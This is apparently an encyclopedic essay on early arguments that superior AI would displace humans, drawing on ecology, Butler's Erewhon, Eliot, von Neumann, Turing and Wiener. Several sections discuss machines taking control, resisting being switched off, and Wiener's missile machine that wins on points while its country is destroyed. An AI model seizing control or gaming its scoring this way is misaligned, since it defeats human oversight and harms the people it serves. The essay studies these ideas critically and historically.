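# Early arguments that a superior artificial intelligence would outcompete humans, and the first proposals for making it friendly

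## What the argument claims and the biology it borrows

The argument that a superior artificial intelligence would outcompete humans is based on a comparison with biology. According to this argument, machines more capable than people would take over the resources people need to live, as a better-adapted species does to a weaker one, and people would dwindle or die out. Samuel Butler, an English writer then living in New Zealand, made an early version of the argument in a letter to a newspaper in 1863, four years after Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. In the 1980s, engineers and roboticists made it again about machines they expected to see built. Some authors extended the prediction to the whole biosphere. Others proposed ways of making AI friendly to people, and disagreed about how far the comparison with biology holds.

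Set out step by step, the argument runs:

1. People will build machines that equal and then exceed human abilities, including the ability to build more machines.
2. Those machines will need energy, matter and room, and so do humans.
3. The supply of these things is limited.
4. Where two populations live on the same limited supply, the one that uses it more effectively displaces the other.
5. Nothing will restrain the machines, whether their own goals, human control or an agreement among their makers.

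Therefore the machines will displace humans.

The argument takes its claim about displacement from biology. Ecologists call it competitive exclusion when one population eliminates another by using the same limiting resource more effectively. The argument also claims that nothing will restrain the stronger competitor. This claim is easy to leave out because plants and insects make no agreements, but people do, and a gardener can keep slow plants alive among fast weeds for years by pulling up the weeds. Proposals for friendly AI are attempts to make the claim about restraint false.

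### Three versions of the argument

In the ecological version, more capable machines take the resources that humans need. This could happen even if the machines were all alike, did not change over time, and had no ill will toward people. An automated industry could cause this by covering the world's farmland with solar panels. To refute this version, a critic has to show that machines and people would not need the same things, or that the machines would leave enough for people.

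The evolutionary version starts from competition among the machines themselves. If many different AI systems exist and some kinds spread more than others, those kinds will come to make up most of the population, whatever their designers intended. Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that even if some developers build AI that is considerate of people, others will build AI that is less so, and the less considerate systems will outcompete the rest. Harm to humans is a by-product of this competition. The evolutionary version would not apply to a world with only one AI, but the ecological version would apply just as much.

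Another argument, by analogy, does not depend on selection or scarcity. Humans have power over other animals because humans are more intelligent, so something more intelligent than humans would have power over humans. Chimpanzees are stronger than people, for example, but the survival of wild chimpanzees depends largely on what people do with forests. This inference rests on a single case, and it supports a loss of control rather than extinction. People have exterminated some species, farmed others and kept a few in reserves at considerable expense. Concluding that humans would go extinct requires a further argument about what the more intelligent party wants.

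Authors often don't separate these three arguments. The abstract of Hendrycks's paper moves from competition among companies to intelligence beyond the human level to selection for selfishness in a few sentences. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), published the same year, treats the topics separately. It discusses natural selection among AIs as one result of a race between developers, and gives the difficulty of controlling agents more intelligent than people its own chapter. The separation matters for evidence, because proof that natural selection does not act on AI systems would refute only the evolutionary argument.

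### Natural selection without living matter

Natural selection is change in a population that follows when its members vary, pass on their traits, and leave different numbers of descendants because of them. The most familiar statement of what it requires comes from the American geneticist Richard Lewontin. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's scheme to three conditions:

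1. The individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour.
2. Individuals of different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates.
3. Parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations. In biologists' shorthand, fitness is heritable.

In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2007) found the third condition stricter than it needs to be. If tall individuals have more offspring than short ones and height runs in families, the next generation will be taller, even if height then stops affecting the number of offspring. From cases like this, he concluded that it is enough for the trait to be heritable. Parent and offspring need only be more alike than two individuals picked at random from different generations.

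None of these conditions requires genes, cells or bodies. Lewontin concluded that "any entities in nature that have variation, reproduction, and heritability may evolve." A population would evolve in the same way whether offspring resembled their parents through chromosomes or through culture. His best evidence from outside living organisms was a set of test-tube experiments by the biologist Sol Spiegelman and colleagues on RNA, a chemical relative of DNA. They mixed the building blocks of RNA with an enzyme that copies it and added a single RNA molecule as a template. Copying errors produced variants, and variants that copied faster took over the mixture. One variant resisted a chemical that slows copying. With the chemical present, the original molecule doubled every 4.1 minutes and the resistant one every 2.0 minutes; without it, both doubled every minute. If the two started in equal numbers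 and supplies lasted, an hour with the chemical present would produce about 42,000 resistant molecules for each original one.

Authors who apply evolutionary theory outside biology often start from some version of Lewontin's list, as *Evolution at the Origins of Life?* observes, and Hendrycks does so for AI. *Natural Selection beyond Life?* (Charlat, Ariew and colleagues, 2021) reports on a workshop where biologists, chemists, physicists and philosophers counted words, ideas and computer programs as obvious candidates for natural selection. The participants cautioned that selection acts on individuals, so an investigator has to be able to tell where one individual stops and the next begins, and that is harder for a program than for a rabbit. They also cautioned that differences in durability alone can sort a population, but changes build on one another over time only if the individuals reproduce.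 A replicator, meaning anything living or built that copies itself, meets this requirement directly, and a machine that people copy may meet it too. Godfrey-Smith points out that the standard conditions don't distinguish natural from artificial selection, so customers can do the selecting when they keep buying one model and abandon another.

Lewontin's conditions do not settle which traits will spread. If people copy the most helpful machines, helpfulness spreads, so the evolutionary version needs a separate argument that selection would favour selfish machines. The conditions also do not imply that any population will shrink. One population drives another out only if something runs short, and Lewontin was explicit that competition for a scarce resource is not essential to selection. His example was two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use, one of which divides faster.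 The slower strain becomes a shrinking share of the total, even as its numbers keep rising.

### Competitive exclusion

In *The Competitive Exclusion Principle* (1960), the American ecologist Garrett Hardin gave the principle its best-known wording: "Complete competitors cannot coexist." He meant that if two populations that do not interbreed occupy the same territory and make their living in exactly the same way, and one multiplies even slightly faster, the faster one will eventually displace the other completely.

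Hardin illustrated the reasoning with an imaginary savings bank that has two depositors and pays one 2 percent compound interest and the other 2.01 percent. Whenever their combined funds reach two million dollars, the bank confiscates one million, taking from each in proportion to what he holds. The confiscations leave the ratio between the accounts unchanged, but the difference in interest keeps shifting it, so the depositor with the higher rate eventually has everything. With annual interest and equal initial deposits, his account would take about 70,000 years to become a thousand times as large as the other. Any difference in rates, however small, is eventually decisive, and Hardin thought that in nature no two rates are ever exactly equal.

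The mathematical treatment goes back to Vito Volterra in 1926 and Alfred Lotka in 1932. In the form that Stratton (2010), in *Competition*, teaches to students, the equations are:

dN₁/dt = r₁N₁ (K₁ − N₁ − αN₂) / K₁

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂ (K₂ − N₂ − βN₁) / K₂

N₁ and N₂ are the sizes of the two populations, and the left-hand sides are their rates of change. r₁ and r₂ are the growth rates when resources are plentiful. K₁ and K₂ are the carrying capacities, the number of each population that the environment would support without the other. The competition coefficient α converts members of the second population into equivalents of the first. If α is 0.5, two members of the second population use as much of the first population's resources as one of its own members does. β converts members of the first population into equivalents of the second. A population grows while the expression in its brackets is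 positive and shrinks while it is negative.

Take carrying capacities of 100 and 150, so that the second population is the superior one. The outcome then depends on the coefficients.

| Both coefficients | First population ends at | Second population ends at |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (nothing shared) | 100 | 150 |
| 0.5 | about 33 | about 133 |
| 1 (complete overlap) | 0 | 150 |
| 2 | 100 or 0 | 0 or 150 |

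With both coefficients at 1, every individual counts the same against both limits. The first population can grow only while the combined total is below 100, and the second can grow until the total reaches 150. Once the total passes 100, the second keeps growing and the first shrinks until none remain.

With coefficients of 0.5, a full second population of 150 weighs on the first like 75 of its own members. That leaves room for 25, so a small remnant of the first population can increase. The second population can likewise increase from small numbers when the first stands at 100. This is the exact condition for coexistence, according to LibreTexts' *Lotka Volterra formulation*: each species must be able to grow from low numbers while the other is at the level it reaches alone. The final sizes come from setting both brackets to zero:

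N₁ = (K₁ − αK₂) / (1 − αβ) = (100 − 75) / 0.75 ≈ 33

N₂ = (K₂ − βK₁) / (1 − αβ) = (150 − 50) / 0.75 ≈ 133

So superiority alone is not enough to eliminate a rival. The second population has the same advantage in every row of the table, but it eliminates the first only where their needs overlap enough. With these capacities, the first population survives as long as α stays below 100/150, or two-thirds, although at α = 0.5 it has still lost two-thirds of its members.

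In the row for coefficients of 2, each population limits the other's growth more than its own, so the starting numbers determine which one survives. Lecture slides from UNBC, a Canadian university, list this among the four possible outcomes of two-species competition. If the first population already stands at 100 and a few members of the second arrive, the bracket in the second population's equation is 150 − 200, which is negative, so the newcomers die out. An inferior population that is there first can therefore keep out a superior one while the newcomers are few.

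The growth rates r₁ and r₂ do not appear in the formulas for the final population sizes. Stratton stresses that they affect how fast the populations approach the end state, not which is the better competitor. In Hardin's bank, by contrast, the rate of increase alone decides the outcome. In the Lotka–Volterra model, a factory's ability to copy itself in a week would only bring the end state sooner. A machine population would threaten people if it used up enough of what they live on.

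The ecological version therefore depends on how large α would be for machines and people. Darwin expected competition to be most severe between close relatives, which in his words "fill nearly the same place in the economy of nature", and a computer is not closely related to a human and does not eat the same food. But α measures the total burden that one population puts on another, so it could still be high if machines used enough of a single shared resource, such as land or sunlight.

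A weaker competitor can survive if it has a resource the stronger one doesn't use. Stratton describes experiments in which the ecologist Gary Belovsky and his students caged two species of Montana grasshopper together. One species prefers grass and refuses broad-leaved plants even when grass is running out. The other eats both, and its numbers never fell below about three per cage, no matter how many competitors the researchers added. Humans might likewise survive on whatever resources machines had no use for. But the model treats the coefficients and the carrying capacities as constants, and an intelligent competitor could change them by finding a use for those resources.

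Hardin admitted that nobody can test the exclusion principle by itself. When two similar species coexist, ecologists conclude that they have missed some difference between the species and look for it. The principle is also a poor guide to which species will survive. For more than a decade, Thomas Park and his collaborators put two species of flour beetle together in closed containers. One species always died out, but under some fixed conditions it was not always the same one. Confidence that machines would win therefore has to come from the premise that they are superior rather than from ecology.

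Hardin also thought people already understand the principle well enough to work against it. Businesses facing a stronger rival form cartels or change their product, and legislatures pass antimonopoly laws to stop competition from leaving a single winner.

### What invasive species show

Species that people have carried into new regions are the obvious evidence for what a newcomer can do, though the roboticist Hans Moravec used an older natural case, the North American mammals that spread south when the Isthmus of Panama rose. *Scientists' warning on invasive alien species* (Pyšek, Hulme and colleagues, 2020) lists invasive species among the causes of 261 of 782 animal extinctions and 39 of 153 plant extinctions. But introduced predators are far more likely than introduced competitors to drive a native species extinct, and the victims are disproportionately species found only on islands. These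 extinctions are therefore good evidence that an unfamiliar arrival can be lethal, but much weaker evidence that newcomers eliminate native species by outcompeting them.

Whether an invasion succeeds also depends on more than which species is better. *Exploring the effects of competition and predation* lists two other factors, the openness of the site and the number of individuals that arrive. In the models of *Introduced species that overcome life history tradeoffs can cause native extinctions*, introduced competitors can drive similar native species locally extinct, most readily when the environment is also changing in other ways. The same paper notes that after past migrations between regions, competing species coexisted for millions of years.

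## Samuel Butler's machines as man's successors, 1863–1879

Samuel Butler was farming sheep in the province of Canterbury in December 1862, when the Christchurch newspaper *The Press* printed his dialogue on Darwin's theory. He illustrated the struggle for existence with the cats that settlers had introduced. Quail had been plentiful until the cats came. Butler wrote that once the cats had thinned out the quail and then the larks, famine would kill the weaker cats and leave the strongest to breed. Darwin saw the dialogue and recommended it to an English editor, probably in March 1863, for its "clear and accurate" view of his theory. R. A. Streatfeild printed Darwin's note alongside Butler's newspaper pieces in *Canterbury Pieces* (Butler, 1914).

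Six months after the dialogue, Butler applied Darwin's theory to machines. He predicted that they would keep humans as a farmer keeps livestock, rather than prey on them as the cats in the dialogue preyed on quail.

### "Darwin among the Machines"

*The Press* printed the letter on 13 June 1863 over the signature "Cellarius". Butler begins by classifying machines as a naturalist classifies living things. He takes the lever as their common ancestor and traces its descendants up to the machinery of the *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship. He says that plants had developed slowly from minerals, that animals had followed plants, and that machines were now a new kingdom, of which people had so far seen only primitive forms.

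In Butler's theory of machine descent, "subservience to the use of man" determines which machines last. People keep making the designs that serve them and drop the others. He thought watches might replace clocks in this way and leave clocks as extinct as the early reptiles. This process comes close to meeting Lewontin's conditions, since designs vary, makers copy earlier designs, and they copy some more than others. Such selection favours helpful machines, but this did not reassure Butler, because in his account people lose their position by relying on machines that serve them well.

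Butler was struck most by how machines had advanced by "gigantic strides" while animals and plants had barely changed. People were also giving machines more and more power to regulate themselves, and he expected this power to do for machines what intellect had done for humans. He predicted that, in the course of ages, people would find themselves the inferior race. They would be morally inferior too, because the machines would have no jealousy, avarice or guilty conscience.

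The letter is best known for its forecast that man will be to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man. He will go on existing, will even improve, and will probably be better off tame than in his "present wild state". (Some recent writers reverse the roles and describe AI as domesticated.) Butler expects the machines to treat people kindly, mainly because each side needs the other. He points out that if every animal in Great Britain except man died and foreign trade stopped, a terrible number of people would die too. Machines without people would be at least as badly off, because they would need people to produce their young, feed them with fuel, repair them, and bury them or work their remains into new machines.

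In the Lotka–Volterra equations, mutual help of this kind makes the competition coefficients negative, because each population increases the number of the other that can be supported. With the earlier capacities of 100 and 150 and both coefficients at −0.5, the two populations would settle at about 233 and 267, each larger than it would be alone. Butler's machines depended on people even more heavily, since without people there would be no machines. As long as that dependence lasts, the machines cannot competitively exclude people, however superior they are.

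But Butler writes that machines depend entirely on people only until they develop reproductive organs of their own. He adds that people would like nothing better than to supply these, and that machinery was already making machinery. Dependence also protects people less than he claims. A farmer feeds a plough horse while he needs it, but has little reason to keep it once he has a tractor. Even animals that people still need are not safe, since people need sheep and eat them. Butler answers that machines cannot eat us, and adds that meat-eating has on the whole made the lower animals happier.

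After promising his readers a comfortable future, Butler ends by calling for war to the death against machines. He wants people to destroy every one of them and return to the primeval condition of the race. If anyone objects that this is impossible, he says, that only proves that "our servitude has commenced in good earnest". This makes his argument impossible to refute, because he counts any refusal to destroy the machines as a sign of enslavement. A simpler explanation for the refusal is that people want what the machines make.

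### A second letter, and machines as limbs

On 15 September 1863 *The Press* printed another letter, more than two columns long, under the heading "From Our Mad Correspondent". Joseph Jones reprinted it in *The Cradle of Erewhon* and thought Butler very likely wrote it. The newspaper reported Jones's opinion in its reply to a reader's letter, *Butler and Mesopotamia* (Primrose, 1960). Primrose was trying to trace a second article on machines, which Butler remembered in 1901 as having appeared in *The Press* "shortly after" the first.

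The September letter fits that date. But Butler remembered that the second article discussed machines from a different point of view and that he had reused it in his novel *Erewhon*. That description fits "Lucubratio Ebria", which *The Press* printed on 29 July 1865, so he may have misremembered the interval. The September letter's place among his writings on machines rests on Jones's judgement.

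By 1865 Butler was back in England. His new essay has a Latin title meaning something like "drunken night-thoughts", and he introduces it as the product of a late glass of hot whisky and water. In it he says that "a previous correspondent of this paper", who was Butler himself, was mistaken to treat machines as living things and expect them to triumph over mankind. Earlier the same month, on 1 July, a London paper called *The Reasoner* had printed "The Mechanical Creation", his enlarged version of the 1863 letter, so he had argued both sides within four weeks and on opposite sides of the world.

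According to the essay, other animals change only through chance and death, over millions of years. Humans also change by attaching things to themselves. A monkey that learned to carry a stick got used to walking upright, then found that the stick could be used as a weapon and a lever. By holding things, it learned to examine them. Butler says bees have a high civilisation but have almost stopped changing, because they have no hands and never thought of adding limbs to their own. Humans did, and became what he calls a "vertebrate machinate mammal", an animal partly made of machines. An umbrella is an organ for keeping off the rain, a pocket-book holds part of the memory, and a railway train is a foot that five hundred people may own at once.

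On this view, there is no mechanical race for people to compete with. Natural selection still operates, and Butler says it preserved the new limbs, but it acts on people together with their equipment, so a better machine makes a fitter person. His two pieces disagree about where an individual ends, the same difficulty that the workshop on natural selection beyond life raised about programs.

People with many limbs then compete with people who have few. Butler argues that the main varieties of the human race are now the rich and the poor. A rich man can go from New Zealand to England whenever he likes, but a poor man's legs will not carry him there. Butler therefore calls the Rothschilds, the banking family, the most astonishing organisms the world has seen. He partly retracts this joke in the next paragraph, but it follows from his premise.

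The reply works well for umbrellas and trains, which do nothing until somebody uses them, but it is weaker for the self-regulating machines that had worried Butler in 1863. A wooden leg counts as part of a man because it goes where he decides to go. The more a machine does without direction, the less reason there is to call it anybody's limb, and the essay does not resolve this objection.

### *The Book of the Machines*

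Butler included both views in *Erewhon* (1872). The novel's narrator crosses a mountain range into a country whose people banned almost all machinery centuries earlier, after a professor persuaded them that machines would supplant the human race. The narrator translates the professor's treatise in *The Book of the Machines* and two further chapters. The treatise repeats much of the 1863 letter, but the professor also answers objections one at a time.

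The professor first argues that machines might become conscious. Someone observing the earth when it was a hot, bare ball would have wrongly denied that anything conscious could ever come from it. He then points out that a potato in a dark cellar sends its shoots towards the window. If this behaviour already involves a little consciousness, machines may have some too. If it involves none, then conscious humans descended from unconscious things, and conscious machines could do the same. The argument shows that nobody can rule out conscious machines, but it gives no reason to expect them.

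The professor says he fears the speed at which machines are becoming something else, not any machine that now exists. He supposes that conscious beings have existed for twenty million years, and points out that machines have made their great advances in the last thousand. He expects no comparable advance in human minds or bodies. He also does not share the admiration for the character of machines expressed in the 1863 letter. Some people hope that human moral influence will keep machines in order, but he replies that it will never be safe to put much trust in a machine's moral sense.

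The professor in *The Machines* answers the most obvious objection, that machines cannot reproduce, by comparing them to red clover, which sets seed only when a humble bee (a bumblebee) carries its pollen. Nobody concludes from this that clover has no reproductive system. He counts the bee as part of that system, and argues that people can be part of the machines' reproductive system in the same way. A critic might add that machines do not produce their own kind, since a machine that makes thimbles was not made by a thimble. The professor replies that butterflies do not lay butterflies either, and that in an ant colony a few members breed for the rest. He thinks it misleading to regard a steam engine as one creature, because it is more like a city in which each part has its own specialised breeders.

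The clover example is a good one because it distinguishes being copied from doing the copying, which people often confuse. Selection requires only that something be copied. But people can decide to stop building a machine, while a bee cannot decide to stop visiting clover. The professor knows this, since he is writing to persuade people to stop.

Another critic says that machines will always be servants, because people abandon any machine that fails to serve them. The professor agrees that machines gain by serving, but says that "the servant glides by imperceptible approaches into the master". He thinks humans would be extinct in six weeks if all machines, all machine-made food and all knowledge of mechanics vanished at once. He argues that machines cannot struggle with one another as animals do, so people struggle for them. Anyone who fails to adopt the best machinery falls behind his competitors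 and may die as a result. Hendrycks's argument about competing AI developers has the same structure. The professor's argument does not require machines to want anything, although he usually writes as if they did.

Butler takes up the question of will in the last of the chapters on machines. The objection is that a steam engine has no choice about running, while its driver can stop it whenever he pleases. The professor replies that the driver chooses to stop only where his employers have told him to or where something blocks the line. The driver obeys because his employers give him food and warmth, and the engine runs because the stoker gives it the same. If two identical cowards met two identical frights a thousand years apart, everyone would expect them to run away the same way. Human conduct looks freer than a machine's, the professor argues, because nobody knows all the causes acting on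 a person.

This reasoning treats people as engines without giving engines any human abilities, so it leaves open whether an engine could ever pursue a goal of its own. It does show that regular, predictable behaviour does not prove a thing is harmless or lifeless, which is all the professor needs at that point. The ecological version of the argument does not require machines to have a will.

### The 271-year rule

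The professor then restates the domestication forecast from the 1863 letter, attributing it to people he despises. They say that machines will rule with a rod of iron but will not eat us, that slaves with good masters are tolerably happy, and that the change will come too gradually to offend anybody. They also say that most people will accept any arrangement that gives them better food and clothing at a lower price. He disputes none of these claims, but he rejects the arrangement because he cannot bear the thought that anything might surpass his race, and he thinks no amount of comfort would make up for that.

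He argues that people would die without any machines, and that suddenly withdrawing steam power would be like doubling the population without adding any food. As a compromise, he asks only that the country destroy the improvements of the last three hundred years. The Erewhonians settled on 271 years after a long quarrel over a kind of mangle, which washerwomen used for pressing laundry. They finally ruled the mangle dangerous and set the limit so that the ban just covered it. According to an earlier chapter, they destroyed every machine that had not been in use for more than 271 years and prohibited all further invention.

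One advantage of the rule is that a date is much simpler to enforce than a judgement about which machines are dangerous, and the professor's whole case was that the danger lay in future development. But the date has no connection with any machine's ability to regulate or reproduce itself, so the rule banned the mangle along with the steam engine.

In *The Colleges of Unreason*, Butler's narrator also learns of a civil war over the ban between "machinists" and "anti-machinists", which lasted for many years and is said to have halved the population. The anti-machinists used every known advance in warfare and invented several new weapons during the fighting. They wrecked the complicated machines and burned the engineers' workshops and books only after they had won. Some machines survived, and about three hundred years later antiquarians were collecting the fragments for museums and working out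 what they had been for, though nobody wanted to use them again.

One author had tried seriously to answer the professor. Butler gives him the argument of "Lucubratio Ebria", often in the same words, including the machinate mammal, the umbrella and the train that serves as a foot for five hundred people. The author adds that a spade lengthens the forearm and turns the hand into a joint. He also sees a different danger, that machines might make people so equal in power that competition among them would slacken and the weak would survive to have children. Eventually the human body might waste away, leaving only a mind served by mechanisms. The Erewhonians thought the professor had the better argument.

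### How far Butler meant it

Several reviewers took these chapters for an attack on Darwin, reasoning that if natural selection leads to rule by steam engines, something must be wrong with natural selection. Alarmed, Butler wrote to Darwin on 11 May 1872, calling the theory that machines would supplant humans "obviously absurd". He said he had first worked it out "for mere fun" and had put it in the novel to show how easily a clever writer can defend an absurd proposition by distorting things a little.

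Samuel Butler told Darwin that his real target was *The Analogy of Religion* (1736), by the theologian Joseph Butler. According to the editorial notes to Darwin's correspondence, Joseph Butler compared the divine government described in the Bible with the principles observable in nature and argued that God was the author of both, and Darwin himself had quoted the book at the front of the second edition of *On the Origin of Species*. Samuel Butler did not name his target in print, partly because he thought the novel already contained enough heresy. In the preface to its second edition, published that July, he says only that the chapters are an example of "the specious misuse of analogy" and that an unnamed book deserved it.

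Butler gave this explanation to a man he admired and feared he had offended, so he had a motive to play down anything serious in the chapters. But the text supports him. The professor, whose whole case relies on evolution, declares at the end that he would lose all self-respect if he believed that any ancestor of his, even a million years back, had not been human. Butler's contradiction was almost certainly deliberate. He had also argued against himself before. Early in 1863 he wrote to *The Press* as "A. M." to criticize his own Darwin dialogue, calling its author rash, self-satisfied and very possibly mistaken.

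Butler took the idea of machines as limbs more seriously than the idea that they would succeed mankind. In 1901 he wrote that the idea of machines as limbs had led him to the theory of his book *Life and Habit* (1877), a theory he still believed "quite sound". He made no such claim for the idea that machines would succeed mankind.

Butler did not believe the argument, but it may still be a good one. Alan Turing cited *Erewhon* about eighty years later when he predicted that machines would take control. If Butler's own diagnosis is right, the fault lies in the analogy. Machines are not a race, they feel no wrath when people neglect them, and they do not agree to serve on any terms. Without the analogy, three claims remain. Machines improve much faster than people do, people come to depend on them so heavily that they could not give them up without many deaths, and those who refuse the better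 machine lose to those who accept it. These claims do not show that machines would ever rule anybody, but they do give reasons to think that people would find it hard to stop building them.

### George Eliot removes the dependence

The novelist George Eliot took up the subject in 1879 in "Shadows of the Coming Race", a chapter of her last book, *Impressions of Theophrastus Such*. In it, the narrator talks with his friend Trost, who is sure that machines will free people from drudgery. Trost says that if someone could clean all of London's streets by pressing a brass button now and then, many brains would be free for higher things.

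The narrator asks why a machine should not eventually find and absorb the material to repair itself, and then reproduce by splitting or budding. Such a machine might arise by design or as an unforeseen result. Unlike Butler's earlier machines, which relied on people for fuel, repairs and reproduction, it would not need people at all. Once it exists, the narrator says, "the process of natural selection must drive men altogether out of the field."

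In Eliot's account, much of the human extinction happens before any contest with self-reproducing machines begins. With less and less to do, most people would have grown feeble and had few and sickly children, while the clever minority would have worn out their nerves trying to follow what the machines were doing. This early decline depends on parents passing on the effects of idleness, which later genetics gave little reason to expect. Eliot's narrator also never says what people and machines would be competing for. Machines that no longer needed people would lack the reason Butler gave for looking after them, but they could drive people out only by taking something people need.

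The chapter is also darker than anything in Butler because the machines that replace humans might not be conscious. Butler's professor thought that machines might become conscious, perhaps more than conscious. Eliot's narrator supposes that consciousness merely accompanies the body's movements and only seems to direct them. If so, machines without it would lose nothing in the struggle, and might even do better. They could come to fill the planet and, while "blind and deaf as the inmost rock", perform operations as intricate as human speech, including orations and discussions of a kind, with nobody to hear them.

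Trost calls this absurd. The narrator answers that it follows from the premises, and Trost asks sharply whose premises they are. The narrator replies that they are nobody's and seem to float in the air like germs. The narrator adds that they are as far from real belief as walking on one's head for a show is from running away from an explosion.

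## Turing, Wiener and Good on machines that outthink their makers, 1948–1965

Butler called his own argument absurd, and Eliot's narrator disowned hers. Between 1948 and 1965, four mathematicians who knew electronic computers firsthand returned to the subject. John von Neumann worked out how a machine could reproduce without human help. Alan Turing gave reasons to think that a computer could match a human mind and then overtake it. Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good asked whether people would still be able to direct such a machine. None of the four paid much attention to whether machines and people would need the same scarce resources, although the Darwinian argument depends on it.

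### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

In a lecture in Pasadena on 20 September 1948, the Hungarian-American mathematician John von Neumann described a machine that would copy itself, unlike Butler's machines, which needed people to copy them. He published the lecture as *The General and Logical Theory of Automata* (von Neumann, 1951).

Living things reproduce without getting simpler, and over long periods some have become more complicated. This puzzled von Neumann, because a machine that makes other machines seems bound to be more complicated than its products. It has to hold both the plan of the product and the equipment for carrying it out, so each generation should be simpler than the last. According to lecture notes in Binghamton University's *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, he was looking for a threshold of complexity above which machines could reproduce with no outside control.

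His imaginary machine sits in a reservoir where all the elementary parts it needs are floating about. It has four components:

- The constructor reads a description of any machine, collects the parts and builds that machine.
- The copier duplicates a description without acting on it.
- The controller makes the constructor build and the copier copy, then puts the copied description inside the new machine and releases it.
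- The description is a coded set of instructions for building the constructor, the copier and the controller.

When the machine runs, it builds a second constructor, copier and controller and adds a copy of the description, so the new machine can repeat the process. The description does not have to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain another, and so on without end, because the copier duplicates it.

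To reproduce, the machine must both carry out the instructions in its description and copy them. Without the copying, its first offspring would have no description and would be sterile, and without the construction, it would produce only copies of the description. A change in the description therefore alters the offspring and also passes to the offspring's descendants. A mistake made during construction usually stops with the one machine, because that machine still carries the original description. Von Neumann says that the description does roughly the work of a gene, in a passage quoted in History of Information's *John von Neumann Compares the Functions of Genes to Self-Reproducing Automata*.

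Von Neumann expected most random changes to the description to leave the offspring unable to reproduce, as many mutations do. But the description can also include a device that plays no part in reproduction, such as a drill. If a copying error makes the drill longer, the machine can still reproduce, and all its descendants will have the longer drill. If the longer drill helps them collect parts faster, they will become more common. Such a population would meet all three of Lewontin's conditions, and once the floating parts ran short, one kind of machine could exclude another. Von Neumann discussed evolution in the last of five lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949, which Arthur Burks edited after von Neumann's death as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*.

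The constructor can build anything someone can describe to it, so the same design could serve as a factory. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, traces the idea of a self-reproducing general-purpose factory to this work.

Von Neumann answered the claim that machines cannot reproduce without people, but only as a matter of logic. His reservoir contains finished parts, and he left aside where they come from and what powers the machine. In practice, as long as people had to mine the ore, make the parts and keep the reservoir stocked, the machine would still depend on them to reproduce, as clover depends on bees. He was trying to explain how complicated things reproduce, whether natural or artificial, and did not present his machine as a danger. It would not have to be intelligent, since it only follows its description.

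### Turing's two broadcasts of 1951

Turing had designed one of Britain's first computers and was working with another at Manchester when the BBC broadcast his talk "Can Digital Computers Think?" on 15 May 1951. It was one of five talks by British computer pioneers on the Third Programme, a radio service for serious music and ideas. Jones (2004), in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*, gives an estimate of about 90,000 listeners for a typical broadcast on that service in 1949.

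Turing argued that a digital computer is a universal machine, meaning that with the right program it can do the work of any other calculating machine. If a brain is also a sort of machine, a suitably programmed computer will behave like a brain. The argument depends mostly on this premise about the brain, which, as Jones remarks, remains controversial. Turing thought that by the end of the century a computer could probably give typed answers that would be very hard to tell from a person's. He did not know how to write the program, but he expected the process to resemble teaching.

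Turing then considered what would happen if a machine thought better than people do. Even if people kept it subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, he said, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled." He compared this with the possibility that pigs or rats might supersede us. He thought hardly anyone would deny that possibility, but people had stopped worrying about it because they had lived with these animals for so long without the animals becoming much cleverer. If machines ever overtook people, he thought, it would almost certainly happen within a thousand years.

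The comparison has the same form as Butler's argument, in which a rival species improves much faster than animals do. But the harm Turing describes in this talk is humiliation, and he doesn't mention machines taking food or land.

Turing went further in "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory", a talk for *The '51 Society*, a BBC discussion programme made in Manchester. He predicted that intellectuals would oppose thinking machines for fear of losing their jobs. He thought this fear was mistaken, because they would have plenty to do trying to understand what the machines were saying. He expected that once machines began to think, they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, as in *Erewhon*.

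Turing's argument does not fully support that conclusion. A government may employ scientists far cleverer than its ministers without losing control to them, and in the other broadcast Turing had allowed that people might keep control of the power switch. *Erewhon* does not explain how clever machines would take control either, because Butler's machines gain it through people's dependence on them. Turing relied on the machines' cleverness, but did not explain how it would stop people from switching them off.

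Turing was also partly joking. Gonçalves (2023), in *Irony with a Point*, reads the two talks as satire on intellectuals who might give up independent thought to keep their power, but holds that Turing sincerely believed in the machines. IEEE Spectrum's *Mocking AI Panic* also describes the talks as gentle mockery with a serious edge. The argument was therefore still being made satirically after it reached the people who built computers. But Turing, unlike Butler, could point to an existing machine and give a theory of how its successors might come to think.

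### Wiener on speed and purpose

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was known for cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) attacked the common belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. Many people had used this belief to dismiss Butler's prediction. Wiener replied that the machines of Butler's day had supplied only power, while the new ones also did a certain amount of thinking.

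Wiener's main worry was speed. People may be able to understand anything a machine does, given enough time to study it, but the machine may have finished by then. He compared this with a driver who sees a wall and reacts after the car has hit it. Wiener assumed less than Turing did here, because a machine that is no more intelligent than its operator can still act faster than the operator can follow.

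Wiener's example of a machine surpassing its maker was IBM's checkers (draughts) program. A simple checkers program scores each possible move by adding up factors such as pieces gained and freedom of movement, each with a fixed weight. A learning program also reviews its past games, calculates which weights fit the wins better than the losses, and then uses them. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, the IBM program could clearly outplay the person who had programmed it, although it was still clumsy at finishing off a beaten opponent.

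Wiener said that such programs escape their makers' completely effective control. This is true in a limited sense. The programmer could no longer predict the program's moves or which weights would win, but he could still switch it off, and it only played checkers.

The danger is greater when the machine's task matters and its instructions are slightly wrong. Wiener imagined a learning machine that decides when to fire nuclear missiles. It could not learn from real wars, because the number needed to train it would probably wipe out humanity. It would have to learn from war games, and if the rules for scoring those games differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points while the country was destroyed. In his more ordinary example, a bottle factory is programmed for maximum production, and its owner goes bankrupt with a warehouse full of bottles he cannot sell.

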